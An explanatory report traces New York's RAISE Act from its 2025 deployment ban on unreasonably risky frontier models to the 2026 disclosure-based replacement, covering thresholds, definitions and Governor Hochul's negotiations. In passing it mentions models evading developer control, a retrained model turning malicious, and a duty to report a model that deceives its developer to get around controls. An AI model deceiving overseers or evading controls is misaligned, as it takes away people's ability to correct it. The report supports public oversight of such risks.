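# New York's RAISE Act: from limits on deploying AI models to disclosure of safety measures

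## What the RAISE Act is and why it has two texts

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is a New York State law regulating companies that develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), developers including OpenAI and Anthropic must register by January 1, 2027 on a website the state opened on November 10, 2026.

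The Act has two texts. The legislature passed the first in June 2025, and Hochul signed it in December after agreeing with legislative leaders that they would soon replace it. This 2025 text required developers to put appropriate safeguards in place and barred them from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of very serious harm. The replacement, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, drops both requirements and instead requires the largest developers to publish a detailed account of how they handle catastrophic risk, and to follow it.

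Engineers and regulators use "mitigation" for any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers, limiting who can use it or guarding it against theft. This report examines what New York stopped requiring of developers' mitigations, what it requires now, and whether the difference matters.

### Which models and which companies

Both texts apply to "frontier models", which they define mainly by the amount of computing used to train them. In training, a developer repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, an enormous set of numbers, to improve its outputs. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, so the total number of operations roughly measures the size of the effort. The threshold is 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros.

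The Act uses computing as a proxy for ability, which is much harder to define in a statute. A company knows roughly how much computing it used to train a model, but it may not know what the model can do before testing it. But a capable model can fall outside the Act if its developer trained it with less computing than the threshold. The first text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), closed part of this gap by covering some "distilled" models, which are smaller models that learn from the output of a frontier model. The replacement covers them only if they cross the threshold themselves.

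The tests of company size differ too. Under the 2025 text, a frontier model's training run had to cost more than $100 million in computing, and its developer's total spending on such runs also had to exceed $100 million. The second text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no cost test. Anyone who trains a model above the line is a "frontier developer", and one whose revenue, including its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer". Only large frontier developers face the heavier duties and the attorney general's penalties.

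A hypothetical start-up that spends $150 million on one training run and has hardly any sales would have carried every duty in the 2025 text. Under the 2026 text, it would have to publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents, but it would not have to publish a framework. By contrast, a rich company that crosses the computing threshold for only $80 million would be covered by the 2026 text but not the 2025 one. Cheaper computing would have made such cases more common. For now, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), both versions cover the most advanced developers. Both also exempt academic research at accredited universities and apply only to models developed, deployed or operated in New York.

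### What legislators were worried about

When the Senate passed the bill, its sponsor's office described it as protection against bioweapons, automated crime and other widespread harm (Gounardes, 2025, *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*). Few people who might want to make a biological weapon know how, and a model that supplied the missing expertise would remove that obstacle. The office cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat and was close to being able to help novices.

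Another concern was crime, especially crime that a model carries out by itself. Software that could break into computers or defraud strangers unsupervised would not be limited by the hours a person can work. The statement also quoted a warning from the International AI Safety Report, the work of a panel of expert advisers, about "society losing control over general-purpose AI". The 2025 text required developers to test for loss of control, among other things. The 2026 text makes it a separate category of catastrophic risk, alongside weapons and autonomous crime.

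The evidence for these worries was uneven. The cases of actual misuse in the statement, such as surveillance in China and scams run from Cambodia, were well short of the scale the Act is about. In the 2025 text, that means at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damages. In the 2026 text, it means more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. For harm on that scale, the sponsors relied on forecasts and developers' tests. The legislature was correspondingly careful in the 2026 text, where it expressed a "concern" in its findings that advanced systems could have catastrophic capabilities unless developers take reasonable precautions.

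### Rules about conduct and rules about disclosure

A state worried about dangerous cars could ban the sale of unsafe ones, or it could let manufacturers sell any car as long as they publish its crash-test results. The ban is a conduct rule. It governs what manufacturers do, so a manufacturer that sells an unsafe car breaks the rule even if it discloses the danger. The requirement to publish is a disclosure rule, and a manufacturer complies with it by publishing the results, even if they show that the car is unsafe.

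Both kinds of rule can fail. Somebody has to decide what "unsafe" means before the ban can be enforced, and may have to do so before the first accident. Publication protects people only if somebody reads the results and can act on them, such as a buyer who chooses another car, an insurer who raises premiums, or a legislature that bans the car the following year.

Some rules fall in between. Suppose each manufacturer must write, publish and follow its own manual for inspecting brakes. A manufacturer that skips a required inspection breaks the law by its conduct, but it also chose how strict the manual would be. The 2026 text contains a duty of this sort, and how far New York retreated depends a good deal on how much that duty constrains developers.

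Gounardes explained the bill by asking whether a parent would let a child ride in a car without seatbelts or airbags. A seatbelt requirement is a conduct rule, and the 2025 text also contained conduct rules, namely the safeguards duty and the deployment limit. They were easy to miss because they sat among duties to publish and report, in a section headed "Transparency requirements". The bill summary that accompanied Gounardes's statement listed the published protocols, incident reporting and the attorney general's penalties, but omitted the ban on deployment.

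### Chapter amendments

A governor of New York who dislikes part of a bill can sign it on condition that the legislature then passes a second bill changing the first. The second bill is called a chapter amendment, after the numbered chapters in which the state collects each year's new laws.

*Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), a guide from the open-government advocacy group Reinvent Albany, explains the practice with an invented case. The legislature cuts the limit on campaign contributions from $18,000 to $2,000. The governor thinks the new limit is too low but does not want to be seen vetoing the bill, so the governor signs it in return for a promise to raise the limit to $12,000. The negotiations are private, and the promise is informal and has no legal force. The limit is $2,000 until the governor signs a second bill raising it. Reinvent Albany knew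 of no case in which anyone had stopped or vetoed an agreed amendment.

The changes range from correcting a wrong section number to gutting the bill. Legislators accept even unwelcome changes because the governor may otherwise veto the bill. New York Focus' *Here’s Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025) observed that overriding a veto is unheard of in Albany, the state capital. "Sometimes you got to swallow it," State Senator Diane Savino said in City & State's *How chapter amendments are helping Gov. Kathy Hochul keep legislators happy* (2021), recalling a bill on mould whose backers had agreed to exempt New York City's public housing authority.

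Hochul has often negotiated such changes. Of the 856 bills that passed in 2025, New York Focus counted 228 that she either vetoed or negotiated changes to, including 140 vetoes. The other 88, about one in ten of the bills passed, had negotiated changes.

So the RAISE Act went through a familiar procedure, but the change was unusually large. The amending bill repealed the Act's entire article of the General Business Law and put a new one in its place. Hochul gave little indication of this in her signing message. She described the agreement as "certain clarifications", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), and listed published frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours and a new state office as additions. She did not say that the ban on deployment would be removed. Reinvent Albany had warned two years earlier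 that these messages sometimes omit specifics.

The main dates are these:

- **March 2025:** Bores introduces the bill in the Assembly on March 5, and Gounardes in the Senate on March 27.
- **June 12, 2025:** Both houses pass the 2025 text.
- **December 19, 2025:** Hochul signs it, with the amendments agreed.
- **January 6, 2026:** Lawmakers introduce the amending bill.
- **March 27, 2026:** Hochul signs the amending bill, which the second chamber had passed on March 11.
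- **January 1, 2027:** The Act takes effect, in its 2026 form.

Under its own terms, the 2025 text took effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which works out to March 19, 2026. Hochul signed the amendment eight days later. On paper, then, New York's ban on unreasonably risky deployment was in force for just over a week, until the amendment moved the effective date to January 1, 2027, when the new article replaces the old.

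### The Californian model

The new article follows California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it has applied since January 1, 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish their risk frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise safety concerns. New York adopted its computing and revenue thresholds and much of its wording. Davis Polk (2026), a law firm, notes that the RAISE Act differs in requiring incident reports within 72 hours, letting a state regulator write further rules, and including no whistleblower protections.

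Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law as well. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists the three states as having legislated on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Out-of-date accounts of the Act

Many descriptions of the RAISE Act still online, including a good number from law firms, present the repealed text as current law. Most date from the winter of 2025 to 2026, when the Act's sponsors had agreed to replace the enacted text but the replacement was still a bill. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* told clients that the agreed revisions were not yet part of the enacted text. Other writers were less clear or never updated what they had written.

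Davis Wright Tremaine's page, for example, mentions the amending bill in an update at the top but mixes provisions from three stages of the Act's history below it. It takes the $100 million threshold and the definition of critical harm from the 2025 text, and the fines of $1 million and $3 million from the deal with the governor. It also lists a yearly independent audit, which lawmakers removed before the June vote. Its table comparing New York with California shows different thresholds for who is covered, $100 million in computing costs in New York and $500 million in revenue in California, but the 2026 text removed that difference. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, still describes the Act as prohibiting deployments that pose a risk of critical harm.

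Vocabulary usually distinguishes the two versions. The 2025 text uses "critical harm", "large developer" and "safety and security protocol", while the 2026 text uses "catastrophic risk", "large frontier developer" and "frontier AI framework". Section numbers don't distinguish them, because the new article kept the old one's title and place in the code. For example, section 1421, subdivision 2, contains the ban on deployment in the 2025 text, but in the 2026 text it requires a developer to review its framework once a year.

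## What the 2025 text required before a model could be deployed

S6953-B, the New York State Senate's final version of the 2025 bill, placed duties on large developers, most of which they had to meet before deploying a frontier model. They had to write a safety and security protocol, put it into practice, publish it, keep records of their tests and have safeguards in place. The bill also banned some deployments.

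### The safety and security protocol

The protocol had five parts. In the first, the developer had to describe "reasonable protections and procedures" that would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm if it implemented them successfully. The developer could choose the protections, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or limiting who could use it. But if the measures would not have reduced the risk even when they worked as planned, the document did not meet the bill's definition of a protocol. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, a podcast episode from about a month before the vote, Bores gave the extreme example of a plan announcing that the company did not care about safety, which he said would be "pretty clearly unreasonable".

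The second part covered cybersecurity. The developer had to describe how it would guard its models against unauthorized access and misuse, "including by sophisticated actors". Bores said this meant nation states, and that normal corporate security probably would not keep them out. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring.

In the third part, the developer had to describe in detail how it would test whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to examine whether the risk would rise if someone misused or modified the model, ran it with more computing power, combined it with other software or used it to create another frontier model, or if the model evaded the control of its developer or user.

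The list is long because a model can be harmless in the form its developer tests and dangerous in another. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, described a project he had contributed to, in which researchers retrained an OpenAI model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The retraining cost about $25, and the resulting model gave malicious answers even on subjects unrelated to code.

But the bill did not name any test that a developer had to run, as Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, pointed out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2025). Developers would have chosen their own tests and decided what counted as passing them.

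Finally, the protocol had to enable the developer or a third party to comply with the Act, and it had to name senior staff responsible for compliance.

### Publication and records

The developer had to write the protocol and "implement" it before deployment, so a company that described a test in its protocol and then skipped it would have broken the law.

The developer also had to publish the protocol conspicuously. It could remove material to protect public safety, trade secrets, the privacy of employees or customers, or information it was legally required to keep confidential. The attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services would receive the same redacted copy. They could then ask for a fuller copy that included trade secrets, from which the developer could remove only what federal law required.

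Test records had to be detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. This is a high standard, since a company can easily report that a model passed without revealing what the testers tried. The developer had to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years, but did not have to publish them. The bill gave officials an express right to see the protocol on request, but no such right to see the test records, which would probably have been disclosed only in an investigation or a lawsuit.

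Some duties continued after deployment. The developer had to review the protocol every year and publish any material changes. It also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. These included the theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of controls, unauthorized use and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. Such an event counted only if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The bill also forbade developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements in these documents.

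Nearly all of these requirements concern documents, and a developer could have met those while deploying a model that its own tests showed to be dangerous.

### The safeguards duty and the deployment limit

Section 1421, subdivision 1(e), required a developer to implement "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". Subdivision 2 prohibited it from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create such a risk. According to Gluck, the ban had a precedent in the original version of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

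Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model can guide someone with no training through making a dangerous virus. The developer adds a filter to block such requests and tests again, this time with experts trying to get round it. The developer then judges the remaining risk from the results, and may lawfully deploy the model only if that risk is reasonable. If the experts fail to get round the filter, the risk may be reasonable. If they get through easily, the developer has to improve the filter, restrict the model to a small group such as vetted laboratories, or hold it back. The records preserve the evidence in case anyone later disputes the developer's judgment.

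The deployment limit could also bar a model that satisfied the safeguards duty. A developer might install every safeguard known to the industry and argue that these were "appropriate", but it still could not deploy the model if the risk remained unreasonable.

The two clauses would have mattered most for companies that publish their models' weights. These companies cannot recall the weights or stop users from retraining the model to answer requests it used to refuse. Because the protocol had to cover testing for modification, a developer could not assume that its safeguards would survive release. Labenz suggested that a company like Meta might be unable to release a powerful model openly. Bores replied that the bill was neutral about open release, and that as far as he could tell no existing product reached the threshold. He doubted that the bill would change companies' behaviour, because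 no board would want its products to kill 100 people.

Accounts of the ban differ on whose judgment counted. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) described it as covering models that "the developer determines" would create an unreasonable risk. Bores explained it similarly, comparing AI developers to tobacco companies that had learned that smoking causes lung cancer. He said companies would be "largely grading their own tests" and would have to act when the results were bad.

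The bill would have banned deploying a model if doing so "would create" an unreasonable risk, whatever the developer believed. A company that ran weak tests and found no such risk could still have broken the law. The developer would have judged the risk first, but if the attorney general sued, a court would have judged it again.

Gluck listed the deployment limit under the heading "Strict Liability", which is misleading. Strict liability makes people pay for harm they cause even if they were careful. The limit applied even if no harm had happened, and it allowed a developer to create a reasonable risk. Bores said this was the familiar legal standard of what a reasonable person would do, but he called that a "totally unsatisfying answer" for a company that wanted to know exactly how much testing was enough. Critics doubted that courts could apply such a standard to frontier models.

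Law firms organized the clauses differently. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) put the ban first, before all the documentation requirements. Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* (2025) listed the ban under "Restrictions" but left the duty to implement safeguards under "Transparency requirements", following the bill's heading.

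### What counted as critical harm

Both clauses depended on the definition of critical harm. The harm had to involve at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages. A developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model also had to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm, and the harm had to come about in one of two ways.

One was the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The word "materially" limited this. Bores said a developer would not be liable if its model gave the same general overview of nuclear weapons that anyone could find through Google.

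The other was what Labenz called "automated crime", a phrase Bores said he would adopt. The model had to act with no meaningful human intervention and do something that would be a crime under New York's penal law if a human did it. The crime also had to require intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Because of the words "if committed by a human", a prosecutor would not have had to show that software can intend anything.

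The definition of critical harm excluded fatal accidents caused by ordinary carelessness in a model's design, and cyberattacks in which a human hacker directed the model at each step. Bores said that the bill did not require developers to consider cyber risk at all, because the danger already existed and "maybe that ship has sailed". His description seems too broad, since a model that broke into computers unsupervised and did $1 billion of damage would apparently have met the definition.

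A further test applied when a person inflicted the harm, as would happen in almost any attack with a biological weapon. The harm counted only if all of these conditions held:

- The developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in bringing it about.
- The attacker's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities.
- The developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it through a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

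This test was hard to meet for bioweapons, the danger the sponsors emphasized most. A developer with hundreds of millions of users might well foresee that one of them would try to build a weapon, but it is harder to say that an attack is a probable consequence of releasing the model. If a court took "probable" to mean more likely than not, a 5% chance of an attack that killed thousands would fall outside the definition, and neither the safeguards duty nor the deployment limit would have covered it. A court might have read the phrase less strictly. But the phrase works better in a lawsuit after an attack than in a decision before one, when the developer has only probabilities, most of them small, to guide it.

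The condition about prevention could also have allowed the deployment of models that nobody knew how to make safe, which a ban on deployment should stop. The developer of such a model could have argued that no design, security measure or protocol would have prevented the harm, so the harm did not count. A court would probably have avoided this problem by treating a decision to withhold the model as a safety protocol, but the bill did not settle the point.

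This test was part of the definition of critical harm, although Baker McKenzie described it as a "legal defense". Putting it in the definition probably made it harder for the state to win a case, because the attorney general would likely have had to prove that the conditions held, whereas a developer would normally have to prove a defence. The 2026 text dropped both "substantial factor" and "probable consequence", as Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) records.

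### Use inside the company

The 2025 text defined deploying a frontier model as using it or making it foreseeably available to others to use, modify or copy. A company that let only its own engineers use a model to write software would therefore have deployed it, even without releasing it. The definition made exceptions for training or developing the model, evaluating it or other frontier models, and complying with federal or state law.

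Labenz had assumed that the bill did not cover internal use. He worried that companies would keep their strongest models to themselves, with weak guardrails, and use them for AI research. Bores corrected him, saying that more of the risk was now coming from internal deployments, "and that's why we wanted to make sure it was covered".

The definition seems to have covered some AI research, the use that worried Labenz. The exception for development mentions only "the frontier model", while the exception for evaluation mentions "the frontier model or other frontier models". This suggests that using a model to build its successor would count as deployment, but using it to test the successor would not. No court considered the question, and a developer would surely have argued for a wider exception.

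Under this definition, a developer that planned to use a model in-house for six months before launching it would have needed its protocol and safeguards in place at the start of those six months. Some readers missed this. Gluck wrote that the bill had no requirements for internal use, although her chart quoted the definition correctly. MultiState wrote only of "releasing" a model.

### Penalties and injunctions

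Only the attorney general could enforce the Act. Civil penalties depended on the severity of the violation, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one. The same maximums applied to every duty in section 1421, whether a developer failed to publish a protocol or deployed a dangerous model. People harmed by a model could not sue under the Act, but they kept any rights they had under other laws. Baker McKenzie wrote that the homeland security division could enforce the Act too, but the division's role was to receive protocols and incident reports.

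The fines were small for companies that had each spent more than $100 million on computing. Labenz said companies had paid sums like $30 million just to settle a lawsuit and move on. Bores expected companies to decide separately from the fines what to do about a risk to the whole of society.

The attorney general could have sought an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, against a deployment before anyone was hurt. For a company that earns its revenue from one main model, an order to withdraw that model would be far worse than a $10 million fine. The attorney general could also have asked for a declaratory judgment, in which a court rules on what the law requires without ordering anyone to act.

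The bill did not require a developer to get approval for a new model, or even to announce one in advance. Before acting, the attorney general would have had to learn of the danger from published protocols, incident reports or whatever employees or outside researchers revealed.

### What lawmakers cut before the vote

An earlier version of the bill was stricter. New York calls each version a "print" and adds a letter when lawmakers amend it. The Assembly's A print dates from May 16, 2025, according to the legislative tracker Open States' *A 6453* (2025), and the Senate's from June 3. Both chambers replaced it with the B print on June 9, three days before the vote, as Open States' *S 6953* (2025) shows. These are the main differences between the New York State Senate's two prints:

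| | S6953-A | S6953-B |
|---|---|---|
| Protections in the protocol | The developer must "specify" them | The developer must "describe" them |
| Checking the protocol | Detailed enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer followed it | No such requirement |
| Harm that another person inflicts | Counts if the developer made it "substantially easier or more likely" | Counts only if it meets the three conditions above |
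| Crime by a model | "Limited" human intervention | "No meaningful" human intervention |
| Independent audit | Every year, with a published report | None |
| Employees who report risks | Protection from retaliation | None |
| Before training | Companies about to become large developers need a basic protocol | No such requirement |

The safeguards duty and the deployment limit are worded identically in both prints. But other changes between the prints began the retreat from conduct rules by narrowing what the two clauses covered and removing the main way of checking whether developers obeyed them.

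The change to the causation test meant that the deployment ban covered fewer models, although its wording stayed the same. Suppose a model makes it much easier to build a biological weapon, but an attack remains unlikely. Under the A print, any attack that followed would have counted as critical harm, so the developer had to consider it when deciding whether to deploy. Under the B print, the developer could argue that an attack was not a probable consequence of the release.

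The audit mattered even more. Under the A print, a third party with access to unredacted documents would have checked every year whether each developer complied with all of section 1421, including the safeguards duty and the deployment limit. The auditor would therefore have had to decide whether the safeguards were appropriate and whether the company should have deployed its models. The lead auditor would have had to sign the results, and the developer would have had to publish the report, with redactions. In the B print, nobody outside the company had to make those judgments about safeguards and deployment unless the attorney general investigated.

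Bores had told The Cognitive Revolution that the bill largely let companies "grade their own homework", with the audit and the reasonableness standard as the only checks. The audit was later dropped and the standard was kept. MultiState reported that the audits had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness, but also that a California working group's final report recommended third-party audits the week of the vote. Labenz pointed out that the organizations that test models depend on the companies for access and are careful not to offend them, and Bores agreed that companies might capture their auditors.

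The change from "specify" to "describe" probably mattered, because a developer that specifies a protection commits to a particular measure, while a description can be quite general. A protocol might specify that two named executives must approve any release of weights, or it might describe "a robust internal approval process". Both versions of the bill required developers to implement their protocols, but a company's failure to do so is much harder to show when the protocol is vague.

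Losing the employee protections may have mattered less. The A print set a penalty of up to $10,000 for each employee a company retaliated against. Bores had already said such a sum was nothing compared with these companies' resources. After the protections were cut, his office said New York's labour law already covered most if not all of the same conduct.

A few of the changes made the bill stricter. Under the A print, protocols and incident reports went only to the homeland security division. The B print also sent them to the attorney general, and it stated explicitly that a known case of critical harm was a reportable incident.

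In the same interview, Labenz asked whether Bores would accept a softer bill that required developers to publish a plan but did less to enforce what was reasonable. Bores answered that the bill already reflected many compromises. The parts he considered essential were standards for the plan, third-party audits, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. About a month later, the bill no longer contained the audits or the whistleblower protections. The deployment limit, which he had not listed as essential, reached the governor with its wording unchanged.

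## How the governor and the sponsors negotiated the amendments

The legislature passed the 2025 text on June 12, 2025, but Hochul did not call for the bill until December 8, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations*, a reprint of City & State's reporting. This gave both sides six months to lobby her. Once she called for the bill, she had ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign it, veto it or agree on changes with the sponsors.

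### Lobbying from June to November

The most visible opponent was the American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI start-ups and venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz. It was already circulating a memo against the bill in June (City & State, 2025). Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* traced the group's spending through state disclosures and advertising records. By early October the group had signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms and spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising, some of it about other New York bills. Google showed the group's RAISE Act advertisements more than six million times. Some of the group's Facebook advertisements supplied a form letter to send to the governor.

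NetChoice, a trade association, also called for a veto in *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act*. Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reported that Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator were backing a campaign for a veto. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their state lobbying on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). The sponsors later said that opponents had spent "millions". That may be true of the industry as a whole, but in the records it examined, Transformer found a few hundred thousand dollars in spending by one group.

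After Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, opponents of the RAISE Act could ask New York to copy that law as an alternative to a veto. Julie Samuels, who runs the New York industry association Tech:NYC, argued that copying it would create a "de facto national standard", since every major technology company operates in both states.

Meanwhile, Hochul was raising money for her 2026 re-election campaign with help from people on both sides of the bill. On October 3, Bores co-hosted a fundraiser at a Manhattan restaurant that brought in nearly $250,000, according to San Francisco Public Press, which credits The New York Times. Samuels and Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the bill, helped her raise money in San Francisco. San Francisco Public Press gives no total for that trip.

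Conway also backed Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). Its funders included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Bores had announced in October that he was running for Congress, and the super PAC set out to defeat him. It had promised to spend $100 million on the midterm elections generally, so Bores overstated the amount when he said, according to Fox News, that he was the target of a $100 million advertising campaign.

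### The governor's draft

On Tuesday, December 9, Hochul sent the sponsors a "redline", a marked-up copy of the bill that crossed out every line and substituted SB 53 almost word for word. Her office did not discuss the details publicly, but the contents are well established. City & State obtained the draft, and Bloomberg Government also saw it for *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025). Issie Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* and David Dayen's report in The American Prospect give matching accounts, both based on people who had read the draft.

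The table compares the draft with the bill it replaced and with the deal that followed.

| | 2025 text | Hochul's draft | Deal of December 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What counts as an incident | Listed events that show an increased risk of critical harm | Mostly harm that has already happened | Mostly the same as the draft, but a reasonable belief that an incident has happened is enough |
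| Safety document | A protocol with protections that would appropriately reduce the risk | A framework on how the developer "approaches" risks | A framework describing "in detail" how it "handles" them |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Ban on unreasonably risky deployment | Yes | No | No |
| Size test for the main duties | More than $100 million in computing costs | More than $500 million in revenue | More than $500 million in revenue |
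| Distilled models below the computing threshold | Some covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Lapowsky pointed out that under the draft a company would have to publish the results of its safety tests but could release a model that failed them. Two of her sources also said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the bill's language to California's, so the draft went further than the industry association had asked. Tech:NYC declined to comment on the claim, but Samuels was publicly recommending the California law at the time.

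The sponsors took the draft as a final offer. Three people with knowledge of the talks told City & State that neither side was willing to move, and that a veto looked likely if Hochul insisted on a straight copy of SB 53. But the sponsors had less to lose from a veto than usual. The largest developers already had to meet SB 53's requirements in California, and one of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing the draft and vetoing the bill. Hochul had said she wanted New York to lead on AI safety, so she presumably did not want to veto the state's best-known AI safety bill. This may explain why the draft turned out to be negotiable.

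### Ten days in December

On December 8, Hochul told reporters that it would be "devastating" if Washington took away states' ability to protect their citizens. On Thursday, December 11, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. WRVO's *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York's AI bill* reported that she acknowledged the order was part of her decision. She sent her draft two days before Trump signed, so the order cannot have been its sole cause. But he had said earlier that week that he would sign, so she may well have written the draft with the order in mind.

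The next day more than 150 parents sent Hochul a letter asking her to sign the bill as passed. Some had lost children to what they described as the harms of chatbots and social media. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a campaign group critical of large technology companies, organized the letter. The parents stressed the deployment limit, writing that a company would have to hold back a model that encouraged self-harm in minors until it fixed the problem. The bill probably would not have required this, because such cases fell well outside its definition of critical harm. The parents also praised the bill for not creating a new bureaucracy, but the final deal created one.

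Bores and Gounardes made their case in public. Gounardes wrote on X that New York could either lead on safety or "cave to the pressure" of technology companies and venture capitalists. Bores saw the super PAC's attacks on him as a warning to Hochul that it might attack her next.

### What the sponsors won and lost

Hochul and the sponsors reached a deal in the week of December 15, and she signed the bill on Friday, December 19. She kept California's text as the base. Gounardes told San Francisco Public Press that her office had insisted on this: "We could not get them to see our point of view on that."

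The sponsors won changes within that text. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* lists the main ones:

- Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, as in the 2025 text, instead of 15 days.
- The 72 hours also start when a developer has good reason to believe that an incident has happened, so it cannot wait until it is certain.
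- The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each listed subject. A company could have described how it "approaches" a risk with a statement of general principles.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services administers the law and can write rules under it.

The amendments added the office, which had no equivalent in the 2025 text. The sponsors' press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), says that fees on developers fund it and describes the $3 million fine for repeat violations as another improvement on California's law. That fine is a tenth of the $30 million in the bill the sponsors had passed.

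The sponsors' largest loss was the deployment limit. They also lost the safeguards duty and the test based on computing cost. Transformer gave Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, as an example of a company the test would have covered. According to Hunton, the 2025 text had also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing to produce. Lapowsky reported that lawmakers had included this provision with the Chinese developer DeepSeek in mind. One of her sources said of the draft, "They just let China off the hook," and the deal did not restore the provision.

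The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline, but it now applies to fewer events. Under the 2025 text, a developer could have to report the theft of a model's weights before anyone was hurt. Under the deal, it has to report a theft only if someone dies or is injured as a result, which is too late for the report to help prevent that harm. Gounardes's spokesman, Billy Richling, told San Francisco Public Press that the senator had written the original provision to close a loophole he had seen in California's law.

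However, the paper went too far in describing the new system as one of reporting after disasters, because the New York State Senate's text of the amendment has one important exception. Even if nobody has been hurt, developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls when the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

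Both sides welcomed parts of the deal. Bores said it had "moved it beyond SB 53" and proved that California's law was not a ceiling. The American Innovators Network thanked Hochul for her amendments in its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* but still complained about a growing patchwork of state laws.

### Why Hochul rewrote the bill

Hochul gave her reason in her signing message, writing that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025). This resembles the lobbyists' complaint that the deployment limit was vague. She also said in a press release that the law created a "unified benchmark" with California (quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025).

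Her critics suspected other reasons. One person who had read the draft told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." Dayen's sources suggested that she had left the bill on her desk for months to collect as much money as possible from both sides. Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, said, "Campaign donations have no impact on government decisions."

The public record does not settle whether fear or fundraising drove Hochul. The industry lobbied heavily, she raised money with the help of both camps, and her draft gave technology groups most of what they had asked for. The super PAC's first advertisement against Bores appeared in the same week as the draft. But the people who told reporters that fear or fundraising drove her were anonymous, and at least one was openly guessing. If donations decided the matter, it is not obvious why the nearly $250,000 from Bores's event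 had less influence than Conway's help. Hochul could also have written the same draft simply because she wanted the same rules as California.

### Passing the amendment

Gounardes introduced the Senate bill to write the deal into law, S8828, on January 8, 2026, the day Newsom said in his State of the State address that New York had "adopted our approach". San Francisco Public Press counted 455 lines in the bill, more than twice as many as in the law it replaced.

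The amendment bill, S 8828, met almost no opposition. The Senate Rules Committee approved it 19–0 on January 20, according to PRIA's legislative tracker, *New York S 8828*. The full Senate passed it 58–1 on January 28, with two members excused (New York State Senate, 2026). The Assembly passed it on March 11. The legislature delivered the bill to Hochul on March 20, and she signed it on March 27 as chapter 96 of the year's laws, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

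### Eight days in March

The 2025 text was due to take effect on March 19. Shortly before the final votes, Richling told San Francisco Public Press that if the amendment was not finished by then, the whole legislative apparatus was "not doing our jobs correctly". The Assembly passed the amendment on March 11, but the legislature did not deliver it to Hochul until March 20, a day late, and she signed it a week after that.

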